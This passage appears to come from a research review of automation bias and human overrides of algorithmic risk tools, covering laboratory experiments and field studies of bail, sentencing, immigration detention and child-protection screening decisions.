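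The two experiments differ in how much reason participants had to reject the advice. In the Washington experiment, the main candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in a single file contradicted the tool's advice, and following it did not mean passing over a better candidate. No single choice was therefore a commission error, even though the choices together were discriminatory. In the Commission's experiment, applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals had their own views about which of these mattered.

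Those views raise the possibility of selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier experiments on it. In one series, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They showed no sign of automation bias, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. But when the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants tended to follow predictions of poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. They did so about equally for algorithmic and human advice. In another experiment, 124 police officers were more inclined to trust a mock algorithm when it confirmed their professional judgement, and showed no general tendency to defer to it.

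Gaudeul and colleagues also report selective adherence, because their professionals followed the generic tool more often when they shared its preferences. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a manager who prefers men will often agree with a tool that prefers men, even if the manager ignores the tool. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with and without a tool. To demonstrate selective adherence, a study would have to show that the advice itself influenced people more when it matched their preferences.

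If selective adherence is real, it could also lead to adverse overrides. An official who readily believes a flag against someone from a distrusted group may disbelieve a pass for that person just as readily. The result about minority teachers concerns predictions of poor performance, so it is direct evidence only about flags.

### Accepting errors and rejecting correct answers

Beck and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected correct ones. Rejecting a correct answer is the laboratory equivalent of a needless adverse override, and an experiment that counts only accepted errors will make every extra rejection look like an improvement. The 2,784 online participants each checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports and judged whether the figures were correct. All ten were presented as an AI's answers, but the researchers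 wrote them and copied the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task. Only the last seven figures counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven figures correctly. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions.

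Lack of knowledge can therefore cause people to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Nobody in the experiment worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many mistakes came from trusting the AI and how many would have happened anyway.

Some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The sceptics rejected more correct figures than the enthusiasts but accepted fewer wrong ones, and they were more accurate overall because more than half the figures were wrong. If scepticism leads someone to reject an extra 10% of wrong answers and an extra 10% of right ones, accuracy rises only when more than half of all answers are wrong, an error rate few agencies would tolerate in a screening tool. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer sceptical officials for a tool that is usually right.

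Half the participants started with three correct figures and half with three wrong ones. The researchers expected this early impression to affect later answers, but it made no difference. The wrong figures may have had little effect on participants who didn't notice the errors.

### Wrong passes and wrong flags

In the flight simulator, students obeyed 65% of wrong instructions and missed 41% of unannounced events. Wrong flags therefore misled them more often than wrong passes did, but the two rates measure different things. Students could avoid obeying a wrong instruction by checking the gauges when it appeared, while they had to monitor constantly to notice an unannounced event. Skitka also counted any response to an unannounced event, even the wrong one, as noticing it.

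Students without the aid missed almost none of the same six events, so the aid plausibly caused most of the misses among students who had it. The figure for wrong instructions has no equivalent comparison, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow. The experiment on electronic prescribing also had a comparison group for missed errors.

Medical evidence may contradict the simulator results on which error people are more prone to make. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are most inclined to accept a machine's guidance and stop looking for evidence when the machine labels a case normal. An explicit "normal" may reassure people more than silence does. Screening tools in courts and benefit offices usually clear a case explicitly, such as with a low score or a recommendation of release, so the medical finding may apply to them better than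 results from a simulator whose aid stayed silent.

More of these experiments included wrong flags than wrong passes. The false fire message and the predictions of poor teaching were both flags, while the simulator and prescribing experiments tested both kinds of error. The hiring experiments are harder to classify, because recommending one applicant over another in effect passes one and flags the other. Researchers could learn more about adverse overrides from experiments that pair a correct pass with a misleading reason to reject it. The closest result here is Beck and colleagues' count of correct figures that participants rejected.

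### Tested remedies

Skitka tried several remedies in a second simulator experiment with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and the rest in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second learned that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the first group's 3.84. The second group obeyed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the first.

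Neither adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction nor adding a second crew member made a difference. No remedy reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent. Training therefore helped against wrong flags but not against wrong passes, possibly because people have a definite moment to check an instruction but no such moment when the aid is silent. Training might work better for court officials, who receive each pass at a definite moment and have a file to compare it against, but this experiment did not test that.

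Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites flight simulations in which holding people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. But imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect in an experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and these pilots may simply be more careful.

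In the experiment on emissions figures, Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this did not improve their performance. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Participants may also have been trying their best already and lacked the knowledge to do better.

Half the participants in the same experiment had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's answer, which is similar to requiring officials to justify an override. This group rejected fewer of the AI's answers, both wrong and right. The abstract emphasises that they accepted more wrong answers, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). A fuller statistical analysis, however, found no difference in accuracy.

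The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a tool's performance. That could backfire in a case like the flight simulator, where students underestimated the aid's reliability, because knowing the true figure might have led them to check it less. Students needed to know which of the aid's instructions were wrong, and they could not have learned that from an average.

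Practice and explanations may not be enough either. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Officials could also record their own decisions before seeing the tool's output, so that they do not anchor on it. Participants in the simulator and emissions experiments saw the tool's answer from the start, so those experiments cannot show whether this helps. Gaudeul and colleagues asked professionals which kinds of applicant they preferred before showing them any recommendations. But every group answered those questions, and stating a general preference is different from committing to a decision about a particular person.

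### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Experimenters usually make the contrary evidence much clearer than it would be in a real case. The simulator's gauges were always right, so following the aid when it contradicted them was always a mistake. A judge's evidence against a tool's recommendation may be an evasive answer or an uncertain allegation, and following the tool may still be the better decision. The 65% compliance rate is therefore weak evidence of how often judges should have rejected a recommendation they followed.

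Planted errors are also more frequent than most agencies would accept from a tool. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, as were four of the seven that counted in the emissions experiment. Frequent errors give people more reason to check, so people using a tool that is seldom wrong may catch a smaller share of its errors, although they would also encounter fewer.

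Participants had little at stake. Those in the emissions task earned £1.95, and the professionals in the Commission's experiment earned a few euros. None of them risked blame for a release that went wrong, so these experiments may underestimate how often officials override passes.

The experiments were also short. The simulator flights lasted little more than an hour in total, whereas a judge may use the same tool for years. With long experience, people could learn when to distrust a tool, but only if they find out about its mistakes. They could also become complacent if the tool is usually right.

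Automation bias persists in some settings with real stakes, although judges in the field show little over-reliance on risk tools. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of clinicians who saw wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart drugs and blood thinners.

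## Field trials and natural experiments

A judge who jails someone flagged by a screening tool might have jailed them anyway, so frequent agreement with the tool does not show that it influenced the judge. To measure influence, researchers need to compare similar real cases in which officials did and did not receive the tool's recommendation. In a field trial, researchers randomly choose which cases come with a recommendation. In a natural experiment, something outside their control, such as a new law or a software fault, determines this, and they must argue that nothing else changed at the same time.

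Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if free, but randomisation also helps with this problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that a trial can still reveal whether a recommendation reduces errors. Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two equal groups. For the first group, judges work without a tool and release 800 people, of whom 160 abscond or reoffend and 640 do neither. For the second, judges see the tool's output and release 780, of whom 150 abscond or reoffend and 630 do neither.

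Random assignment should give each group about the same number of people who would abscond or reoffend if released. Judges with the tool therefore prevented ten more bad outcomes than judges without it, but they also needlessly detained ten more people, so the total number of errors was the same. The method gives the difference in errors between the groups, but not the number in either one.

### The Dane County trial

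Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to their own trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before leaving jail. The researchers had a PSA recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in about half, chosen at random. The design assumes that defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the recommendation, so showing it could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision.

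A recommendation of a signature bond is a pass, and a recommendation of cash bail is a flag. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a pass | 599 | 613 |
| Of these, judge set cash bail | 89 (14.9%) | 70 (11.4%) |
| Cases with a flag | 344 | 335 |
| Of these, judge gave a signature bond | 195 (56.7%) | 162 (48.4%) |
| All cases in which judge set cash bail | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

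When the judge saw the PSA, 11% of passes ended in an adverse override, meaning that the judge set cash bail anyway. The judge set cash bail in 15% of equivalent cases without knowing that the defendant had passed, so these overrides do not necessarily reflect distrust of the tool. Seeing a pass made cash bail about 3.5 percentage points less likely, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Lenient overrides were much more common, as the judge rejected almost half of the flags after seeing them.

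The judge agreed with the PSA, counting both passes and flags, in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it. The overall share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed.

Ben-Michael and colleagues measured accuracy by counting two kinds of error. The judge could give a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or set cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. When the researchers examined passes and flags separately, they found no sign that the PSA helped the judge choose better cases to override.

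An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, also found little overall effect on decisions. It reported tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men it rated risky. The PSA had no substantial effect on racial differences.

No one in the trial let the PSA decide alone, but the researchers could calculate its best and worst possible results. Following all its recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge set, especially for non-white defendants. The judge did better than the PSA at predicting missed court dates if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a miss (W/M of 1.63 or more). For violent crime, the judge did better at any ratio above 0.35. Below those ratios the researchers could not tell which was better, and they found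 no ratio between 0.01 and 100 at which the PSA was clearly better. They also tested Llama 3, an older language model, and found that it too would have set needless cash bail more often than the judge.

Overall, this judge's departures from the PSA seem to have been worth allowing. But most of them were lenient, and the PSA's main fault was recommending cash bail too often, so the result is much better evidence for overriding flags than for the 70 adverse overrides.

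The trial covers one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their analysis of the interim data as an illustration of their method, not the trial's final result. The trial's design may also understate the tool's influence. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), a guide to such trials, distinguishes designs that randomise decision-makers from those that randomise each decision, as this one did. Randomising decisions removes differences between judges from the comparison, because the same judge decides cases with and without the score. But a judge who learns from the PSA in one case may apply the lesson in a later case where the researchers have withheld the score, which would make the two groups of decisions more alike.

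### Recommendations without new predictions

The judge in Dane County received a risk estimate and a recommendation together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates them using a change in Kentucky law. Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. During the period she studied, a court employee phoned a judge within 24 hours of each defendant's arrival in jail. The employee described the case and could mention the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), and the judge decided within minutes.

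In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail. The law made no recommendation for people at high risk and did not change how risk was calculated. Albright could therefore compare how decisions changed for the two groups. Any general shift in judges' attitudes should have affected both.

The law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences so that a change in which defendants came before a judge would not distort her results. Among the remaining 131,000 or so cases, the law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by about 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%. Lenient decisions increased at every risk score that carried the new recommendation.

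Albright then compared defendants on either side of the threshold between moderate risk (a score of 13 out of 24) and high risk (14), who were treated differently despite nearly equal scores. After the law, scoring just below the threshold raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges heard one group described as "moderate" risk and the other as "high". The remaining 6.2 points are her first estimate of the recommendation's effect. This is a relative increase of about 40%, since only 16% of defendants who scored 14 were released without money bail.

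The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimates that they had already used it in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases puts the effect of the recommendation itself at between 30% and 40%, or roughly five or six extra lenient decisions for every hundred defendants near the threshold. She also examined defendants facing minor charges who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges had little need of the tool to recognize these defendants as low-risk, yet lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 points.

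Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability, meaning the blame they could expect for a release that went wrong, as well as conveying information. Information alone should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level, but a judge who had followed the recommendation could point to the legislature that made it. In the override rule, the reduced liability lowers M, how bad a miss feels to the judge, so the judge needs stronger evidence to override a pass.

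McLaughlin and Spiess expected fear of criticism to do little to stop people from overriding a pass. Albright's explanation implies that it would deter some of these overrides, because the public sees releases that go wrong.

Her results fit other explanations too. The recommendation came from a state law, so some judges may have accepted it as the legislature's view of how much risk to tolerate. Judges who rejected it also had to give a reason, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Either could have led to more lenient decisions even if judges feared blame as much as before.

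Even with the recommendation, Kentucky judges required money from more than half of the people whom the law said to release without it. Adding the 15-point increase to the starting level of 31% gives about 46% released without money. In Dane County, the judge overrode only 11% of passes. The systems' different thresholds explain part of this gap. Kentucky passed about 90% of defendants, including many from whom judges were used to requiring money. Dane County's framework passed 64%, and the judge there gave signature bonds to about 75% of defendants without seeing the PSA. A generous threshold will produce more adverse overrides than a strict one even if the judges are equally cautious.

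An earlier draft (Albright, 2024) also reported that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical risk scores, mainly because judges who served populations with more Black defendants responded less to it. Albright thought the recommendation might give judges weaker political cover in those places. The racial result deserves some caution because the abstract of the 2025 version no longer mentions it, and the draft's estimate of the main effect, 50%, was higher than the later one.

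### How long the influence lasts

Kentucky's data end two years after the law took effect. Virginia's data cover a longer period. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. The tool scores people convicted of felonies and recommends diversion, a punishment other than imprisonment, for some of those it rates as low risk.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), summarising the results in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, write that high scores from the tool led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but that judges used the scores less over time. If judges were becoming complacent, their reliance should have grown. The decline suggests that an effect measured soon after a tool is introduced may overstate its long-run influence.

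Judges were often lenient to young defendants despite high risk scores. They may have accepted the estimated risk but still favored a lighter punishment, because youth can be a reason for mercy even when it raises the chance of reoffending.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that judges gave Black defendants longer sentences relative to the tool's advice, while age, employment and marital status predicted leniency. They suggest that bias against another group may explain the racial difference. Facts known to the judges but not to the researchers could also have contributed.

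The tool did not produce the gains in public safety that its designers expected. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation for diversion, and estimated that sentences would have been shorter, imprisonment less common, and reoffending slightly higher. The simulation assumes that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score. If judges had good private information about whom to imprison, full compliance would have caused more reoffending than they estimated.

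### Removing the pass

Kentucky's government added a lenient recommendation, whereas US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed one. ICE officers use a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whom to detain among the people the agency wants to deport. Until June 2017, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the decision to a supervisor. After the change, it could only recommend detention or refer the decision. The tool has since become the subject of lawsuits.

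Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the change to estimate its effect. Releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers could still release someone when the tool recommended detention, but they followed those recommendations only slightly less often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

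The change made releasing a low-risk person an override. Before June 2017, an officer who did so might have been following the tool's recommendation. Afterwards, the officer had to reject a recommendation to detain or get a supervisor's decision. If Albright is right about liability, the officer also lost the protection that a release recommendation had offered if the person later absconded or committed a crime.

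The ICE case also shows that a low rate of adverse overrides can be misleading. Once the tool stopped recommending release, officers had no release recommendations to override, so adverse overrides fell to zero even though officers were detaining more people. They could now detain someone whom the old tool would have recommended for release without overriding the new one.

It is less certain how much of the fall in releases came from the missing recommendation. Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so officers received different information about risk as well as different advice. Hausman's comparison can rule out a gradual hardening of attitudes, which would not have produced a sudden drop, but not the effect of the changed predictions. The size of the drop is at least consistent with the result in Kentucky, where adding a lenient recommendation increased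 lenient decisions by about half before Albright adjusted for other changes.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Bail judges rarely learn that a particular score was wrong, but a software glitch at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how officials respond when a score is wrong. Workers there answer calls alleging child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each report for investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a risk score for each case. A worker who screens in a report despite a low score makes an adverse override.

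Because of the glitch, workers sometimes saw scores that misestimated the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared how workers treated wrong and correct scores. As Lee and colleagues report, the workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

A worker who trusted or distrusted all scores alike would have followed wrong and correct scores equally often. The difference therefore suggests that workers were using other evidence about the family, which was good enough to help them recognize some of the errors. The glitch resembles the planted mistakes in laboratory experiments, except that the workers were doing their usual job and their decisions affected real children. The difference does not show that they caught most of the errors.

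People do not always show such discernment in experiments. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. The hotline workers may have done better because they had information beyond the score. A randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University also suggests that such information is valuable. Schechtman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions were plausibly based on context the algorithm did not use.

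Cheng and colleagues studied whether workers' discretion at the Allegheny hotline reduced or increased racial disparities. They compared the workers' actual decisions with those the tool would have made on its own. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went to investigation, and the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%.

This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the glitch because it sets actual decisions against calculated ones. A smaller gap also does not show that workers chose the right cases. But the result differs from the findings in Kentucky and Virginia, where discretion appears to have disadvantaged Black defendants. Letting officials override a tool does not have one predictable effect on racial disparities, so an agency would need to measure the effect in its own decisions.

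### Scores without recommendations

A 2022 experiment tested whether college admissions officers respond to the particular score they see. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective US university that received 19,545 applications. They built two models that were about equally accurate at predicting who would be admitted but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it. Because the models were about equally accurate, the experiment did not deliberately assign any applicant a score from a worse model.

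When the scores differed, showing the higher one raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so a rise at the top of that range would increase their chances by about a quarter. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out one that would matter to an applicant.

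The officers had essays and recommendation letters as well as the score. The university did not use any score as a cut-off, and the officers received no pass or flag to accept or reject. The effect may be smaller than Albright's because officials respond more to an explicit recommendation than to a modest change in a prediction. Admissions officers may also trust their own reading of a file more than a busy judge can trust their own judgment during a phone call.

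### Deference to the tool or to superiors

The field evidence on judges looks very different from the flight simulator results, where students obeyed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research does not suggest over-reliance by judges, and that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They cite frequent overrides and the declining influence of the Virginia tool. They also cite a combined analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment after courts introduced such tools, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Almost all the evidence comes from the United States.

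Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The simulator's aid relieved students of constant monitoring, whereas a judge at a bail hearing may have formed an opinion of the case before considering a score. Laboratory participants who have already formed an opinion can also be reluctant to change it. In an experiment on predicting reoffending that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

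Judges who often override a tool may also still have automation bias. A judge might reject half of a tool's flags and still overlook contrary evidence in the half they follow. Researchers can detect this only if they know which recommendations were wrong, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did at the hotline. The Dane County trial provides a limited check, because over-reliance on bad recommendations should have made the judge less accurate when the PSA was available. The researchers found no significant change in accuracy.

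ICE officers, by contrast, appear to have followed their tool closely when it recommended detention. After the 2017 change, only about 5% of all decisions were releases, so releases against a recommendation of detention made up at most that share. One possible reason is that ICE officers answer to supervisors who can reverse them, while judges decide independently. Hausman's finding that supervisors overruled more releases after the change supports this. An officer who expects to be overruled has little reason to disagree with the tool, whatever they think of it.

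The other studies suggest that independence is not the whole explanation. Kentucky's judges did not need a supervisor's approval for their bail decisions, yet a recommendation changed their decisions substantially. Albright's account suggests this is because even an independent judge can fear the public's reaction to a release that goes wrong. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides, but they still departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones.

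Whether overrides need a supervisor's approval may matter less than which ones supervisors are likely to approve. At ICE, supervisors increasingly reversed departures in one direction, those that favoured release. An approval requirement may not discourage overrides in the same way if supervisors will accept a good reason. This explanation would fit both agencies, but none of these studies tested it directly, and officials also used the two tools for different decisions.

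A simpler possibility is that ICE officers mostly agreed with the tool about detention. They released only about 10% of people even when it could recommend release. Hausman's study had no group of officers working without the tool, so it cannot show how many people they would have detained unaided. In Dane County, the judge agreed with 70% of the PSA's recommendations without having seen them. ICE could distinguish agreement from deference by withholding its tool's output in a random share of cases. It could also test the role of supervisors by randomly varying which releases need their approval.

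## Court records: judges who detain people the tool would release

If a court records both the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision, researchers can count overrides by many judges over several years, but it is harder to find out whether those overrides were right.

### How often New York judges follow a pass

In New York City, staff interview people in holding cells before their first hearing and score them from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to attend every court date. The tool, called the Release Assessment, then recommends release on recognizance, recommends against it, or recommends that the judge consider all options. Release on recognizance means release on a promise to return, without bail or supervision, so recommending it counts as a pass. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares the tool's recommendations with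 judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023.

| Most serious charge | Share of people who passed | Passes that judges followed | Recommendations against release that judges followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges followed nearly all of the tool's advice against release but rejected much of its advice to release. The judge in Dane County, by contrast, rejected advice against release far more often than advice to release.

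In New York, when the tool recommended releasing someone charged with a violent felony, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. In another 29% of cases, they departed from the tool nearly always by ordering supervised release, which is stricter than the tool's recommendation but leaves the person free. The adverse override rate for violent felonies is therefore about 70% counting supervised release, or about 41% without it.

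Goh and colleagues also could not tell whether judges had looked at the recommendation. Some may have decided without seeing it and happened to agree or disagree with it.

### Attendance or danger

The New York tool estimates only whether someone will return to court. A judge who overrides it may agree that the defendant will attend every hearing but fear a shooting in the meantime. The pattern of overrides suggests that some judges reasoned this way. In violent felony cases, judges followed 48% of the tool's release recommendations when the charge was assault, but only 11% when it involved firearms or other weapons. Yet an earlier study cited by Goh and colleagues found that people charged with felony weapons offences were more likely than others to attend court, after adjusting for other factors.

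New York judges may set bail only to secure a person's return to court, not because they think the person is dangerous. But the same law lists many factors that judges must consider, and amendments in 2022 applied three of them to every case: past violations of protection orders, a history of using or possessing firearms, and whether the alleged offence involved serious harm. A judge could take these as permission to weigh danger. Other judges may not be estimating a probability at all. One told the behavioural research group ideas42 (2021) that they had never thought about release in those terms.

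If judges were weighing danger, the New York data cannot show whether they were right, because the data contain no rearrests. The tool's accuracy in predicting court attendance does not answer that question.

The danger defendants pose probably doesn't explain why judges followed the tool more often in some boroughs than in others. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed 72% of passes in the Bronx, 58% in Brooklyn and about 40% in the other three boroughs. Differences between boroughs remained after Goh and colleagues adjusted for charges, criminal history and demographics. In Queens, the share of passes that judges followed in violent felony cases fell from 38% to 27% in two years. Each borough has its own district attorney, whose bail requests may influence judges, but the study was not designed to measure this.

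### Racial differences in New York

The tool recommended release for nearly the same share of Black (78%), Hispanic (78%) and white (77%) people charged with violent felonies. Judges followed that recommendation for 26% of Black people, 32% of Hispanic people and 43% of white people. They set bail or ordered detention for 44%, 39% and 29%, respectively.

Goh and colleagues argue that these gaps arose because judges gave too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing. The tool already includes both, so these judges would be counting them twice. Some of the extra caution may still be sensible, because a criminal record lowers a person's score, and a judge has more reason to doubt a recommendation to release when the score is only just high enough.

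Differences in criminal history, housing and other factors explain only part of the racial gap. Adjusting for them shrank the gap between Black and white people from 17 percentage points to 9 for release, and from 15 points to 6 for bail. Racial bias could account for some of the remaining gap. Details of the charges could too, because the data grouped offences broadly, with robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping in a single category.

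### The missing outcomes

A validation study of the New York tool looked at people charged with a violent felony whom the tool would release. Of those who were free before trial, 92% attended every court date. This figure doesn't show that judges needlessly set bail for most of the others, because judges may have detained the people most likely to miss court. The records cannot show how those people would have behaved if released.

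Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate those missing outcomes. They studied a large mid-Atlantic US city that was one of the first to adopt a pretrial risk assessment tool. The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The study defines misconduct as a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The more detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same headline results as the published article in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

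The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime. It recommends detention only for people with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases, and passes everyone else. Judges detained 12% of the people who passed and released 54% of those the tool flagged. Because passes were so much more common than flags, adverse overrides slightly outnumbered lenient ones, at about 10 in every 100 cases compared with 8 or 9. This makes the city a better test of adverse overrides than Dane County, where most overrides were lenient.

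The 12% includes people who stayed in jail because they did not pay their bail. In some of those cases, the judge may have expected the person to pay and go free.

### Separating skill from strictness

Suppose a judge and the tool each choose 80 of the same 100 defendants to release. They agree about most of them.

| Defendants | Number | Number who would commit misconduct if free |
|---|---|---|
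| Both would release | 70 | 9 |
| Only the judge would release | 10 | 4 |
| Only the tool would release | 10 | 2 |
| Both would detain | 10 | Does not affect the comparison |

Of the 80 people the judge releases, 13 commit misconduct, a rate of 16.3%. Of the 80 the tool would release, 11 would do so, a rate of 13.8%. Angelova and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first, which here gives 2.5 percentage points. A positive number means the judge did worse than the tool.

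The comparison separates skill from strictness because the judge and the tool release the same number of people. A judge who released only 60 people might have a lower misconduct rate simply by taking fewer risks, so the researchers would compare that judge's releases with the 60 defendants the tool rated safest. If the judge ranked people exactly as the tool did, the difference in misconduct rates would be zero, however many recommendations the judge had overridden. It is above zero only when the judge releases riskier people than the tool would have.

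An adverse override that reflects only a judge's strictness therefore counts neither for nor against the judge. The measure shows whether judges detain the right people given how many they detain, but it cannot show whether they detain too many.

In a real court, the figure for the ten people whom only the tool would release is missing because the judge jailed them. Angelova and colleagues estimated it using the court's rota. The court sits day and night, and about 60 judges take turns. Once the time of the shift is taken into account, chance largely determines whether a defendant gets a strict or lenient judge, so different judges decide the cases of similar people.

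Judges differ in how many of the people who pass the tool's threshold they release. If judges who release 80% of them see a misconduct rate of 16% among those released, and judges who release 90% see 15%, a straight line through these two points gives 14% for a judge who releases everyone. That judge would leave no outcomes missing, so 14% is also the rate the tool would produce by releasing everyone who passed. With real data from 62 judges, the line gave 13.8%. The researchers repeated the calculation at other score thresholds to match the tool's release rate to each judge's.

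Assigning cases to judges by chance made the records much more informative because it allowed a comparison between judges. Without that comparison, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0%, if every jailed defendant would have committed misconduct if released, to 98%, if none would have.

### Most judges did worse than the tool

At the same release rates, misconduct among people the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than among those the tool would have released, a relative increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and the rest did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random. Letting the tool choose whom to release, without changing how many, would have prevented about 300 incidents of misconduct a year.

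The researchers also calculated that if judges had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people judges actually released. The total number of incidents would still have been higher, because more people would have been released. For every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have led to about 147 incidents. Jailing the other 170 people therefore prevented about 15 incidents, which is worthwhile only if an incident is at least ten times as bad as a needless detention.

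These numbers imply that only about 9% of the people in jail would have committed misconduct, well below the rate among those released. Judges are unlikely to have consistently jailed the safer people. A simpler explanation is that the 14.7% estimate, which has a margin of error of about two percentage points, is slightly too low. If the true figure were 15.9%, the two groups would have been equally risky, and the judges' choices as a whole would have been no better or worse than chance.

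The share of judges who did worse than chance is uncertain for the same reason and could plausibly be as low as 40%. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more certain, because the margin of error on the 90% figure is about 12 points.

That margin is wide enough to leave some doubt about whether any judge was better than the tool. Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. Differences between judges seem to last. Judges who did one percentage point worse than the tool in the first half of their cases did about 0.7 points worse, on average, in the second half. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the spread, but this does not prove that the best judges beat the tool.

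### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a stronger and a weaker group to learn what distinguished good overrides from bad ones. The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it. The stronger group included every judge with less than a 90% estimated chance of being worse than the tool, so some of its members may have been slightly worse than the tool.

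The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, for people with similar scores. They also treated the facts used in the score in much the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people who were on probation or parole than others with the same score, although the score already includes their probation or parole status.

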